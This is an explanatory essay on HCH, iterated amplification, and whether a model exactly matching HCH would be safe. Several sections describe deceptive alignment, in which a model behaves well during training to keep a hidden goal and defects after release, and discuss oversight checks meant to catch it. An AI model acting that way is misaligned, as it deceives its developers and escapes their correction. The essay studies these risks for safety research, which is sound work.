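# Whether a model that exactly matches HCH would be safe whatever its internals

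## HCH, amplification and distillation

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI safety about how far one person's judgment could reach with enough help. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the same machine. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came up with the idea, wrote it up in January 2016, and reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He offered it as his best way so far to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" and acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

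Nobody can run HCH, because a single answer would take far too much human labour. Researchers can instead try to train a machine-learning model to give HCH's answers, which is the aim of a method called iterated amplification. Even if the model matched HCH on every question, its internals, meaning the computation that produces its answers, could look nothing like a group of people consulting one another. People disagree about whether the match alone would make the model safe, and much of the disagreement is about how HCH works and what the training determines.

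### One question, down the tree and back

In Christiano's description of HCH, a person named Hugh has a question-answering machine. Whatever he types in, the machine returns the answer Hugh himself would give if he had such a machine. Using it is therefore equivalent to consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The copies form a tree, with the original Hugh at the top and a branch for each question that he or a copy asks.

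Christiano and Dario Amodei used the task of defending a collection of servers and routers as an illustration in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). If Hugh is given this task, he cannot hold the whole network in his head, so he first asks the machine what attacks threaten the servers. The copy of Hugh who receives this question also finds it too large, so he asks his own machine, among other things, whether a certain line in a log file looks suspicious. A third Hugh reads the line, sees forty failed logins from one address within a minute, and answers yes without needing a machine.

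His reply goes up to the second Hugh, who combines it with the other replies he has collected and writes a page on attacks against the servers. The Hugh at the top reads the page, asks a fresh copy about the routers, and finally asks another copy how the two sets of attacks might interact. He has to paste both pages into this last question because the new copy knows nothing of what the earlier copies did. He then uses the reply to write his answer, though no one in the tree has looked at the whole problem in detail.

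The tree ends only if Hugh behaves sensibly. In the comments under paulfchristiano's post, Vaniver pointed out that if Hugh passes on every question unchanged, he creates an infinite tree in which no one does any work. If he answers the questions he can and splits the ones he can't, he should get his answer back. He can also pass along a count of how many times he and his copies have already split a question, and a copy who gets stuck can reply that he made no progress. The definition doesn't require Hugh to do any of this, and Christiano agreed that when a chain of questions never ends, more than one machine may fit the definition.

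### What one answer would cost

Another commenter, cousin_it, proposed a finite version to make the idea easier to judge, with ten levels of people, ten questions per person, and one day of thinking each. The top level has one person, the next has ten, and so on down to a billion in the tenth. That makes 1,111,111,111 people, so a single answer takes about 3 million years of labour. An eleventh level would multiply that labour by ten, and HCH as Christiano defined it has no bottom level.

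Working in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. If everyone sends out all ten questions at once, the answer could come back within ten days, but only with a billion copies of Hugh working at the lowest level, and there is no way to make them. If Hugh asks his questions one after another so that each can build on the last, as he did with the servers and routers, the waits add up, and someone has to freeze time for him until each answer arrives.

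Christiano guessed that a tree of this size could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass each other pointers (references that stand in for long messages). He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. His questioner was less optimistic too, because a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. This disagreement is about how useful HCH would be, and a tree too weak to be useful could still be safe.

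### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Amplification means producing better answers by letting a person consult many copies of the current model. Distillation means training a single model to reproduce the answers of that slower combination of person and copies. Iterated amplification alternates the two. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge unaided, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.

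The idealised method runs in rounds. First, developers collect a person's unaided answers to many questions and train a model, M(0), to imitate them. The training score, called the imitation loss, measures how far the model's answers are from the answers it should copy. Next, the same person answers questions by splitting each one into parts and putting those parts to M(0), and developers train M(1) to imitate the resulting answers. M(1) then gives in one step what took the person and several calls to M(0). In general, M(n) imitates the person consulting M(n−1). The final model, called the distilled model, is the imitator whose safety is in question.

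Amplification and distillation don't require HCH's own answers as training data, and nobody has those answers. In 2016, Christiano wrote that a predictor trained on what a person says after consulting that same predictor is "totally different" from a predictor trained on HCH. He expected the first to make worse predictions and to be easier to build.

Training the model takes far less human labour than running the tree. In the ten-level example, each training answer takes one day of one person's time plus ten calls to the previous model. If each round needed 10,000 answers, ten rounds would take 100,000 person-days, or about 274 years of work. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the labour needed for one answer from the tree, and the finished model can answer further questions without the person.

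Christiano and colleagues trained one model continuously rather than in separate rounds. It started out answering at random, so at first it gave no useful help to a person consulting it. The model learned to answer easy questions first. Once it did so reliably, the person could break slightly harder questions into easy ones, and the model learned from the results. This process repeated with progressively harder questions. To save human time, they also trained a second model to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers, and used it in the person's place to generate training data.

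Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The model learned each problem almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a hand-written algorithm took the human's place, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

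For safety, the results in Christiano and colleagues' paper matter less than its remark that the distilled model will generally not mirror the tree's structure. The tree serves only to produce training data, and developers discard it afterwards. The model may solve a problem as a whole where the person broke it into parts. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving the parts independently can be much less efficient. But it also means that nothing in the training forces the model to think like a group of careful people, even when it answers like one.

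OpenAI called the idea very early-stage in 2018 and planned to bring in real people later. The closest thing to a recent insider's account of what became of it comes from Geoffrey Irving, who worked on a related proposal to train models by having them debate each other. In a 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he said he thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind plan to handle misaligned superintelligent systems with character training, "some version of scalable oversight", and a lot of monitoring. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising models on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Amplification is one of these methods, but Irving did not single it out.

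An undated forum post, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, is gloomier and carries less weight, since its writer did not work on the programme. The writer reported that Ought, an organisation that tried to show that people can solve problems in small separate pieces, had become mostly inactive after those attempts failed. But the writer doubted that the failures ruled out amplification, because Ought wanted pieces that someone could finish quickly, which amplification does not require. The argument about exact copies is unaffected either way, since it concerns what a perfect result would be like, not whether anyone is close to one.

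### What perfect copying would produce

A short proof by induction shows what the rounds lead to if every model copies its target without error. Write H(Q) for the person's unaided answer to question Q, and H(Q, f) for their answer when the machine on the desk is f. Let T(0) be a tree of one person, which answers Q with H(Q). Let T(n) be HCH cut off at depth n, where the person at the top consults T(n−1), so T(n) answers Q with H(Q, T(n−1)). The ten-level tree above is T(9). Perfect distillation means that M(0) answers every Q with H(Q) and M(n) answers every Q with H(Q, M(n−1)).

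The claim is that M(n) and T(n) give the same answer to every question. For n = 0 both answer with H(Q), so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for n−1. A person who consults M(n−1) then gets, word for word, the replies that T(n−1) would have given, whatever the person asks. After the same replies the person writes the same answer:

H(Q, M(n−1)) = H(Q, T(n−1))

The left side is M(n)'s answer and the right side is T(n)'s answer, so the claim also holds for n. By induction from zero, it holds at every depth. If the person's answers to the same question can vary, "the same answer" becomes "the same probabilities over answers", and the proof still works as long as each call to the model draws a fresh answer, as a fresh copy of the person would.

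The step from n−1 to n assumes agreement on every question the person might ask, including odd subquestions deep in the tree that no outside user would think of. Agreement on a sample isn't enough, because when the copies are imperfect, errors from the lower levels can travel upward. The step assumes nothing about how M(n−1) arrives at its replies, so a model that simulated a billion people would serve as well as one that ran some unrecognisable shortcut.

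HCH is the limit of a tree of depth n as n grows. If training reaches a point where another round changes nothing, the model answers as the person consulting that model would, which is the defining property of HCH. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, states that the limit assumes a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Exact equivalence, where the distilled model gives HCH's answer (or HCH's probabilities over answers) to every possible question, is therefore an idealisation that no training run reaches.

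### Outer and inner alignment

The argument about exact copies applies only if distillation trains the model to imitate answers. Developers could instead train for approval, where the model proposes an answer, the person grades it with the help of other copies of the model, and training raises the grade. A model that did this perfectly would give whatever answer earns the highest grade, which may be one that fools the grader rather than the one HCH would give.

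Training by imitation can still fail at outer alignment or inner alignment, terms that come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment concerns whether developers would like a model that really was trying to meet the training objective. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces such a model. For imitation, Hubinger reduces the outer question to whether HCH is aligned, meaning whether its answers come from an attempt to do what people want. That depends heavily on who is in the tree and what policy they follow, and he grants that they might carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose.

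The inner question arises because training selects a model by its answers, and several kinds of computation can produce good answers. One kind is a search through possible plans or actions for the one that best meets some criterion. That criterion is the model's inner goal, and it may differ from the objective that developers trained the model on.

On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained the difference with a maze. Developers train a model to reach the end of small mazes, where they always put a green arrow. They then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that learned to reach the end still goes there, while a model that learned to reach the arrow navigates just as skilfully but stops at the arrow. The two behaved identically during training, so nobody could have told them apart from that behaviour alone.

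Hubinger also described a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to pursue a different goal later. Suppose its inner goal is to reach green arrows, and its computation takes into account that training will change any model that heads for them. The best way to keep that goal is then to go to the end of the maze until after release, when nobody will correct it. In both cases, the model's behavior eventually reveals the wrong goal on some input, either a maze with a misplaced arrow or a situation that arises only after release. A model exactly equivalent to HCH would have to give HCH's answers on those inputs too.

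## The argument that an exact copy inherits HCH's safety

Because an exact copy gives HCH's answers even to questions that developers never tried, there is a short argument that it is safe whatever its internals look like:

1. HCH is safe.
2. The distilled model gives HCH's answer to every question, or the same probabilities over answers.
3. The safety of a question-answering system depends only on its answers.

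If all three premises are true, the distilled model is safe. Any danger in a real system must then come from premise 2 being false, meaning that the model and HCH differ on some question.

Premise 2 shows only that the model is safe in its answers, meaning that they do no harm that HCH's answers would not have done. If HCH is harmless, as premise 1 states, then the model's answers are harmless too. The argument needs premise 3 because a computer can do things other than answer, such as break into another machine while it works out a reply.

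An exact copy is as safe as HCH on any given question, but it could do more harm in practice because it would be easier to run and people would use it more. Suppose the people in HCH, through tiredness or error, give a dangerous answer to a certain kind of question once in a million times. An exact copy does the same, so anyone who asks it a million such questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. HCH would be just as risky over a million questions, but nobody could practically ask it that many.

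Premise 1 also assumes that only one machine fits the definition of HCH, but more than one may. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it suggested a bad one, which returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person reading it into giving the same answer. Christiano replied that someone would have to rule such machines out. Trees of fixed depth avoid this problem because the people at the bottom answer without a machine.

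### Copying one person

The argument is easiest to assess when the target is a single person. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a critique of Christiano's approach, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018. He was sceptical of almost everything in the approach, but he granted that an exact imitation of a human would have "exactly the same alignment properties as the human". He considered Christiano reasonably aligned, and was more or less willing to give him control of the universe, expecting him to give it back later.

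Yudkowsky valued exact imitation because it would avoid what he called the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube (X), scoring each program by how many scrambled cubes it solves and how many moves it takes. A program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals (Y), and this would not change its score.

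To catch Y, the developer would have to think of radio signals and everything else a program could do besides solving cubes. The developer wants a program that the system optimised only for solving cubes, and no simple test measures that. Yudkowsky thought a careless team could train on the easy score at once, while a careful one would have a new problem to solve. He guessed that difficulties of this kind would together add about two years to the careful team's work.

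Christiano located the problem slightly differently. In his terms, training on the cube score optimises the system only for X, but is liable to produce a system that itself optimises for Y as an inner goal.

With an exact imitation of Hugh, the developer doesn't need a test for Y. Asked for a cube solver, the imitation writes any given program with the same probability that Hugh would. If Hugh would never hide a transmitter in the program, neither will the imitation. The developer relies on Hugh's honesty and competence, which people have some experience judging, instead of a list of every harmful extra.

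Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would get around the problem, but wrote that he didn't find it plausible and that his approach did not depend on it. Yudkowsky had argued that copying someone exactly is often harder than outdoing them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose moves a scholar can't tell from those of the master Shusaku than to build one that beats him, and a person far cleverer than a pocket calculator still needs pencil and paper to imitate one. A system that learns to match a person in every detail must be able to represent something equivalent to a human brain. Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would already be a superintelligence, so developers would face the danger before they had the safe copy.

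Christiano, who came up with HCH, hoped to deal with X-and-only-X in two other ways. One is informed oversight, where a smarter overseer understands a weaker system's thinking well enough to tell when an action serves a hidden purpose. The other is to look for situations where a system is most likely to behave badly, or to understand its internals well enough to show that it won't. He expected both to be hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced he was doomed. So he didn't rest his hopes for safety on an exact match.

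Other researchers put more trust in imitation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and asks a demonstrator for guidance less and less often as it learns. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, its probability when the imitator acts instead has an upper limit. If the event is dangerous, this limit is a form of safety, and it applies to outcomes rather than to the imitator's goals. An exact copy is the extreme case, in which the two probabilities are equal.

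*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) answers six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. Some of these came from Yudkowsky and Christiano, and another was the argument from deceptive alignment. The paper's claim is narrower than the three-premise argument in that it covers only extinction, and a system can do a great deal of harm short of that. It also concerns imitating humans as they are, so applying it to a tree of a billion copies of one person requires a further step.

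### What a perfect score guarantees

Hubinger calls a training loss "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that gets the best possible score on it is aligned, meaning that it is at least trying to do what people want. He argues that there is a strong case that imitating HCH has this property, because only models that answer as HCH does get the best possible score.

A common choice of imitation loss shows why. For each question, the developers look up the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer and charge the model the negative logarithm of it. Let p(a) be the probability that the person gives answer a, and q(a) the model's probability for it. The average charge is

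−Σ p(a) log q(a)

and it is lowest only when q(a) = p(a) for every answer. Suppose the person says yes nine times out of ten. A model that also gives yes a probability of 0.9 pays 0.325 on average, using natural logarithms. At 0.8 it pays 0.362, and at 0.99 it pays 0.470, so being too sure costs it as well. If the score covers every question, a model with a perfect score must match the person's probabilities on all of them. The induction from unaided answers upward then leads to HCH.

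But the score covers only the questions in the training data. Hubinger notes that developers would have to keep enlarging that data during training for the optimum to be exactly HCH. He accepts that the guarantees for a finite set of questions are poor, and leaves that problem to inner alignment research.

Hubinger finds it much harder to say what other training methods lead to at their best. If developers train each model to win a person's approval, they get a tree in which people alternate with models that try to win the approval of the people below them. He expects people to be easy to fool in such a tree. If developers train models to debate each other before a human judge, researchers have to work out how a superhuman debater would argue. HCH contains only people, so he thinks researchers can reason about those people and how they interact.

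Although no training run reaches a perfect score, Hubinger thinks it matters what one would mean because of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes hard for it. A model that gets better at earning approval may at some point start earning it by deceiving people, whereas one that gets better at matching HCH comes closer to HCH. In his view, knowing that the end point is good makes this kind of failure less likely, though he grants that deceptive alignment can still occur on the way there.

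One commenter objected that no loss that depends only on answers could meet Hubinger's definition, because for any model with a perfect score, there is another that first hacks the operating system and then gives the same answers. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output. That deals with the hacking, but it requires a much broader notion of "answer".

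Another commenter asked why the definition included the word "trying", since a model with a perfect score would simply do what people want. Hubinger answered that even HCH makes honest mistakes, and he wanted a definition under which it would still count as aligned. The people in the HCH tree do try to do things, but the definition applies the word to every model with a perfect score, and that score depends only on the model's answers.

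### Safe in its answers and aligned in motive

This leaves two possible conclusions, which people often confuse. One is that an exact copy gives safe answers. The other is that it has aligned motives, meaning that it tries to do what the people it serves want. Yudkowsky's phrase "alignment properties" could refer to either. Hubinger's definition concerns motive, although his case for HCH depends on what the optimal models do.

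The three premises establish only the first conclusion. Even if everyone in the tree is sincerely trying to help, which is more than premise 1 requires, premise 2 implies only that the copy gives the same answers. Premise 3 links those answers to safety and does not involve motive. Concluding that the copy is trying to help would require a fourth premise, that two systems with the same answers to every question must be trying to do the same thing.

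Hubinger and colleagues give an example of why that needs a separate argument. In a training environment, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The developers reward light from the lamp. A system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp both press the button as often as they can, so they behave identically.

The training data does contain some evidence of the right goal, since the reward comes with the light and not with the press. But training selects a system for its behavior, and both systems behave the same way, so training may keep the one with the wrong goal.

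The example proves less about an exact copy of HCH. In another room with a light switch on the wall, the system that wants light might leave the button alone, revealing the difference between the two systems. An exact copy must match HCH on every input, which is like behaving the same way in every room. Whether two different goals could produce the same answers everywhere is a harder question, usually discussed using the examples of an imagined table of stored answers and an actor who never drops the role.

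The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to ask questions of a frozen model, whose weights don't change after the comparison with HCH, because safe answers may be enough. Someone who wants to trust the model with new duties or train it further has more reason to care what it is trying to do.

### Why an exact copy cannot wait and then turn

Deceptive alignment is the main reason people worry about a model's motives when its answers look fine. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for it. The model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its weights, or it would gain nothing by protecting that goal. The model must also represent that training is selecting for a particular objective and have some idea what that objective is. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, because otherwise it would have no later chance to pursue its own goal.

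They use a robot on a small grid to show what waiting gains. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. The robot has five runs, and the developers update it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in either of those runs, the next update gives it the developers' goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, no update changes its goal, and it can go to B in the last three runs.

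Hubinger and colleagues call the switch at the end defection, and exact equivalence rules it out. Suppose a distilled model with a goal of its own answers just as HCH does until a question mentions some event that happened after the model's release. It then tells the user to leave a port open on a server, where HCH would have said to close it. Premise 2 is false of this model, because that question is one of all the possible questions and the model's answer to it differs from HCH's.

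Exact equivalence covers questions that nobody asked in training. This holds even if the cue is something that developers cannot fake in a test, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that would take today's computers centuries, because someone could still type the cue into a question.

A model may also misbehave without a cue. Hubinger has pointed out that a model which can't tell whether it is still in training could gamble, pursuing its own goal some of the time and behaving well otherwise. If it gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times to a question where HCH never would, its probabilities over answers differ from HCH's, and premise 2 fails again. If a model exactly matches HCH, neither a cue nor gambling can make its answers more harmful than HCH's.

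A model that exactly matches HCH may still have a hidden goal. Hubinger and colleagues say that long training could produce a model that fully serves the training objective, but only as a means to a goal that training never changed. If that model kept giving HCH's answers after the threat of modification had gone, premise 2 would give no reason to call it unsafe. Its answers would be safe even though its motive was misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues consider deceptively aligned models dangerous because they expect them to defect once it is safe to do so, but that expectation doesn't help identify such a model beforehand.

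The argument moves the whole problem of deceptive alignment into premise 2. During training, a deceptively aligned model gives the same answers as an exact copy would, so a developer who has only a perfect training score can't tell which one they have. The score is evidence about the questions in the training data, but premise 2 covers all questions. The conclusion may be correct and still be of little use to a developer who can't check that premise.

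Hubinger therefore proposes inspecting the model as well as training it to imitate HCH. In one proposal, a person with access to the model periodically tests it with inputs designed to make it misbehave and examines it with tools that reveal some of its internals. In another, the overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and developers train the model to lower that estimate while also training it to imitate HCH. He thinks that if HCH can be imitated without catastrophe, training the model to lower the estimate shouldn't change what a perfect model would do.

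He is less sure that the overseer would catch a deceptive model, which might start hiding its deception before anyone looked. It might be easier for the overseer to check indirectly, by asking whether the model chooses its answer by some fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, or by the answer's consequences. Hubinger calls a model that uses a fixed standard myopic. Such a model has no long-term goal that deception could serve.

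All of these checks except the trick inputs look at how the model works as well as what it answers. If premise 2 is true, nobody needs them to make the answers safe, but they are among the few ways to get evidence that the premise is true.

### Whether HCH is safe

Premise 1 is also disputed. Christiano described to Yudkowsky a tree of people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of whom understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man produces Chinese he doesn't understand by following rules for shuffling symbols. In Yudkowsky's view, people's good intentions affect what they bring about only to the extent that they understand what they are doing. If kind people work through a computer program by hand, and none of them can tell what it is for, their kindness has no effect on what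 it does.

In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky asked how people who can learn algebra in a day could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were running just such a program. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents that have none, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning people could still carry out a harmful optimisation. He thought simple tasks should be used to test whether difficult work can be split up without one.

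Hubinger argued that HCH is "just a bunch of humans", and that if they follow an instruction not to run arbitrary programs, there is a strong case that it is aligned. One commenter replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, yet it often does things no intelligent person would decide to do. Another feared that a misleading argument or blackmail could corrupt one person in the tree, who would then pass it on to the rest. Showing each person only a little text at a time might prevent this, but then it is unclear how the tree could do complex work without running programs that nobody in it understands.

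Hubinger regarded that last point as an objection to HCH's usefulness, not its safety. A commenter replied that safety alone is trivial, because people who refuse to answer anything except simple arithmetic make a perfectly safe tree. Hubinger accepted this and clarified that he meant a tree of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete than to be misaligned. That is a guess about likelihoods, and much weaker than premise 1. Christiano had noted the same tension when he first described HCH. A more guarded person makes a tree that is more likely to reflect their interests but less able to do anything.

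The plausibility of premise 1 therefore depends on how difficult the tree's task is. The premise is easy to believe if the tree does arithmetic and much harder to believe if it designs new AI systems. If HCH recommends a harmful design because nobody in the tree understood it, an exact copy is equally likely to recommend that design, so the copy can be no safer than HCH.

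## What "the same answer to every question" has to cover

Premise 2 is that the model gives HCH's answer to every possible question. It doesn't specify which tree the model has to match, how the model's answers to different questions may be related, or whether anything a computer does besides answering counts. On one reading, a model can satisfy the premise and still give a user an answer that no tree of careful people would have produced.

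### Which person, and what the question can change

Rafael Harth, another commenter under paulfchristiano's post, described HCH as a family of schemes that vary by person and by how long each copy may think. Hugh with an hour per question produces a different tree from Hugh with a day, and a model that matches one will usually fail to match the other. The definition has to specify both settings, as well as Hugh's instructions and starting state, because he might refuse a request at nine in the morning that he would approve at midnight.

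Nobody will ever ask the real Hugh most of the possible questions, so HCH's answer to one of them means what he would have written. In the forum post *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Lukas suggested that when a model copies a person's labels, developers can make this precise by treating the world as fixed and varying only the input that the person reads. Suppose a user types that it is 2035, the war is over, and a certain port should now be open. The model must then answer as today's Hugh would if he read those words, and he might not believe them.

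A model trained to continue text from the internet has a different task. Given text that begins "Hi I'm Lukas and", it has to infer who is probably writing and what the world must be like for them to have written it. Lukas noticed that this becomes strange for questions that are very unlikely to appear in the training data, such as one containing the correct factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be too hard to factor. The likeliest world containing such a question might be very odd, and he was unsure whether that would cause trouble. Fixing the world removes the difficulty, because the person reading the factors is still today's Hugh.

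### Many machines can fit the same equation

Even for a fixed Hugh, the definition of HCH may pick out more than one machine. As before, write H(q, f) for the answer Hugh gives to question q when the machine on his desk is f. HCH is a machine M that satisfies

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q

A solution of this equation is called a fixed point because Hugh, when he consults M, writes exactly what M would have answered. Amplification tests a model only against this equation, so any solution gets a perfect score, whether or not it resembles the tree the developers had in mind.

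If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and copies its reply, then H(q, M) is just M(q). The equation becomes M(q) = M(q), which every machine satisfies, including one that tells every user to switch off the firewall.

A Hugh who tries harder can still end up in a loop. Asked whether he can trust the login server, he asks his machine whether he can trust the server's log. The copy who gets that question asks his own machine whether he can trust the login server. If each of them repeats the reply he gets, a machine that answers yes to both questions satisfies the equation, and so does one that answers no to both, even though nobody has looked at the server.

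cousin_it's brainwashing "universal answer" is a more alarming solution of the same kind. He also imagined a machine irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. He asked what the other solutions look like, and whether a method that approximates HCH without simulating many people would arrive at the right one. Christiano agreed that there is a whole class of solutions when the questions don't bottom out, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

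The universal answer works on every question only if Hugh consults the machine before answering anything. If he answers "What is 2 + 2?" by himself, the machine must return 4. But the universal answer could still be the machine's answer to a large group of questions. Suppose Hugh begins every hard question by asking how best to approach it. That is a hard question too, so the next copy asks how best to approach the question of how to approach it, and so on without end. No copy in this chain receives a reply that somebody worked out, and a machine that returns the universal answer to all of these questions satisfies the equation on them. A rule against asking the same question twice wouldn't help, because each question is longer than the last.

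The equation can also have a solution that training never reaches. Suppose Hugh passes each yes-or-no question to the machine and writes the opposite of its reply. The only solution is then a machine that answers yes exactly half the time. If Hugh would answer yes with probability 0.9 without help, and each model copies him perfectly, then M(0) answers yes with probability 0.9, M(1) with 0.1, M(2) with 0.9, and so on forever. Nobody expects Hugh to behave like this, but the example shows that two common descriptions of HCH can differ, because the equation has exactly one solution while the sequence of ever deeper trees has no limit.

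Extra solutions are a problem for Hubinger's claim that imitating HCH is outer aligned at optimum. The universal-answer machine would also get a perfect score, so if the claim is true, that machine must be aligned. Lukas pointed out a similar problem with models that predict the future when people act on the predictions. Such a model might score best with predictions that lead people to make the world more predictable. Where several predictions are equally good, someone has to check all combinations of them. The universal answer is an extreme case, because everyone who reads it becomes perfectly predictable.

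The danger depends on how developers train the model. If they start from Hugh's unaided answers and copy perfectly in each round, M(n) is the tree of depth n, and the universal answer can appear only if Hugh would write it himself. Training one model continuously is riskier, because the person supplying the training answers consults a half-trained model. If that model produced an answer that people tend to pass on, the next batch of training data would contain more of it. cousin_it raised this as a possibility and offered no evidence that it happens.

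### Only one solution is left if every chain ends

In the same discussion, Richard Kennaway suggested that Hugh should ask the machine only questions "smaller" than his own, in some sense that rules out an endless chain of ever smaller questions. This rule makes the solution unique. Suppose for now that Hugh always reacts the same way to the same words and asks only finitely many questions before answering.

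Let M be a solution of the equation for which every chain of subquestions ends. The tree below any question then contains finitely many people, so it has a longest chain. Call that chain's length the question's height. A question that Hugh answers without the machine has height 0. Let N be any other solution. We claim that M and N give the same answer to every question.

At height 0, Hugh never uses the machine on his desk, so M(q) and N(q) are both his unaided answer.

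Now suppose that M and N agree on all questions of height less than k, and take a question q of height k. Let Hugh answer it once with M and once with N. He starts from the same words both times, so he asks the same first subquestion. Its height is less than k, so the two machines give the same reply. He therefore asks the same second subquestion and gets the same reply to that, and he continues in this way until he writes the same answer:

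H(q, M) = H(q, N)

Since both machines satisfy the equation, the left side is M(q) and the right side is N(q). By induction, M and N agree at every height, and since every question has a height, they agree on every question.

The proof requires the chains to end when M is on the desk, but not when N is, and it assumes only that N satisfies the equation. If the intended tree always finishes, no brainwashing machine can be a second solution. But if the tree fails to finish on even one question, a second solution may give different answers to that question and to every question that leads to it. A program computing the unfinished tree would run forever and return nothing, so it's more accurate to treat HCH's answer to that question as undefined than to pick one of the possible answers.

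Developers could prevent endless chains by having Hugh pass along a limit on the number of splits. This produces trees of fixed depth, but it also limits how many steps the work can take.

Requiring every chain of subquestions to end does not force the tree to be small. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a mathematical post, describes a Hugh who traces what a simple computer does, one step at a time. When asked for the computer's state after step i, he asks about its state after step i−1 and about the neighbouring symbols in its memory, then applies the rule for a single step. When asked about step 0, he reads off the starting state. Every chain ends because each subquestion concerns an earlier step. A question about step 1,000,000 needs only a seven-digit number, but the longest chain below it is a million questions long, and the number of people in the tree more than doubles with each step.

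Kennaway doubted that this gained much, since Hugh would only get the answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. This is roughly right, although the ten-level tree would take Hugh about 3 million years to work through by himself.

### How answers go together

The real Hugh doesn't react the same way every time, so premise 2 also allows a match in probabilities. But a model could match the probabilities for each question separately without matching them for combinations of answers, and a user may rely on several answers at once.

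Suppose an HCH tree misses a flaw in a particular piece of server code 1% of the time. If two separate trees review the code, the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a model also misses the flaw 1% of the time, but all its copies choose their answers using the same random number, which the data centre redraws every hour. In any given hour, either every copy misses the flaw or none does. Each of the model's answers, on its own, has exactly the same probabilities as HCH's. But two copies reviewing the code in the same hour both miss the flaw 1 time in 100, and asking twenty copies in that hour is no safer than asking one.

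The errors don't have to coincide completely to do damage. If each review misses with probability p and the correlation between two misses is ρ, both miss with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 0.0011, which is eleven times the figure for independent reviews.

The imitation loss doesn't detect the difference, because it depends on the probability the model assigns to each answer, and the model with the hourly number assigns the right probabilities. The fault is in how the software picks an answer from them. Developers could detect it by asking for reviews in pairs. Among 10,000 pairs spread over many hours, they should expect one double miss if the answers are independent and about a hundred if the copies share the hourly number.

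Coinciding errors also affect the next round of training. Suppose Hugh approves code only if two copies of the current model find nothing wrong. If the copies are independent, he approves the flawed code 1 time in 10,000. If they share the hourly number, he approves it 1 time in 100, and the next model, trained to imitate his decisions, will be a hundred times more likely than HCH to approve the code, even when a user asks it only once. The induction from perfect copying to HCH avoids this by assuming that each call to the model samples its answer independently.

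Christiano's hopes for making amplification reliable need something similar. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagined having an "irresistible urge to watch the world burn" one day in a million. He wanted to combine many copies of himself into a group that would go wrong far less often, say one day in a billion. He thought this was probably possible, because a large group is very unlikely to have more than one bad member at a time. In a group of three that decides by majority, the chance of at least two going bad on the same day is about 3 in a trillion if the copies fail independently. If they always fail together, the chance is still one in a million.

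HCH's copies share some failures too, because they are all Hugh. If he has never heard of a certain kind of flaw, every copy will miss it every time. A model that exactly matches HCH should reproduce that blind spot. The 1% in the example applies to one fixed piece of code and covers only what varies between readings, such as where his attention wanders. Christiano's original definition of HCH doesn't mention such variation, so anyone using the definition has to stipulate that the variation is independent between copies.

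A stronger definition of matching would look at whole lists of answers. For any list of questions, the model must give each possible list of answers the same probability that separate trees would give it. If the trees are independent, this is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(a₁, …, aₖ) = p(a₁ | q₁) × … × p(aₖ | qₖ)

The later questions may depend on the earlier answers, since Hugh often decides what to ask next after reading a reply.

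The product rule deals with the two reviews but not with answers that depend on outside events. A model's misses could be independent of one another in every test, yet the model could always miss the flaw when an attacker has submitted the code. If attackers submit the code rarely enough, its average miss rate can still be 1%. The definition should therefore require that, given the question, the probability of an answer doesn't depend on anything else, including the time, who is asking and the model's other answers. This condition also implies the product rule, because each answer keeps its usual probability whatever the other answers are.

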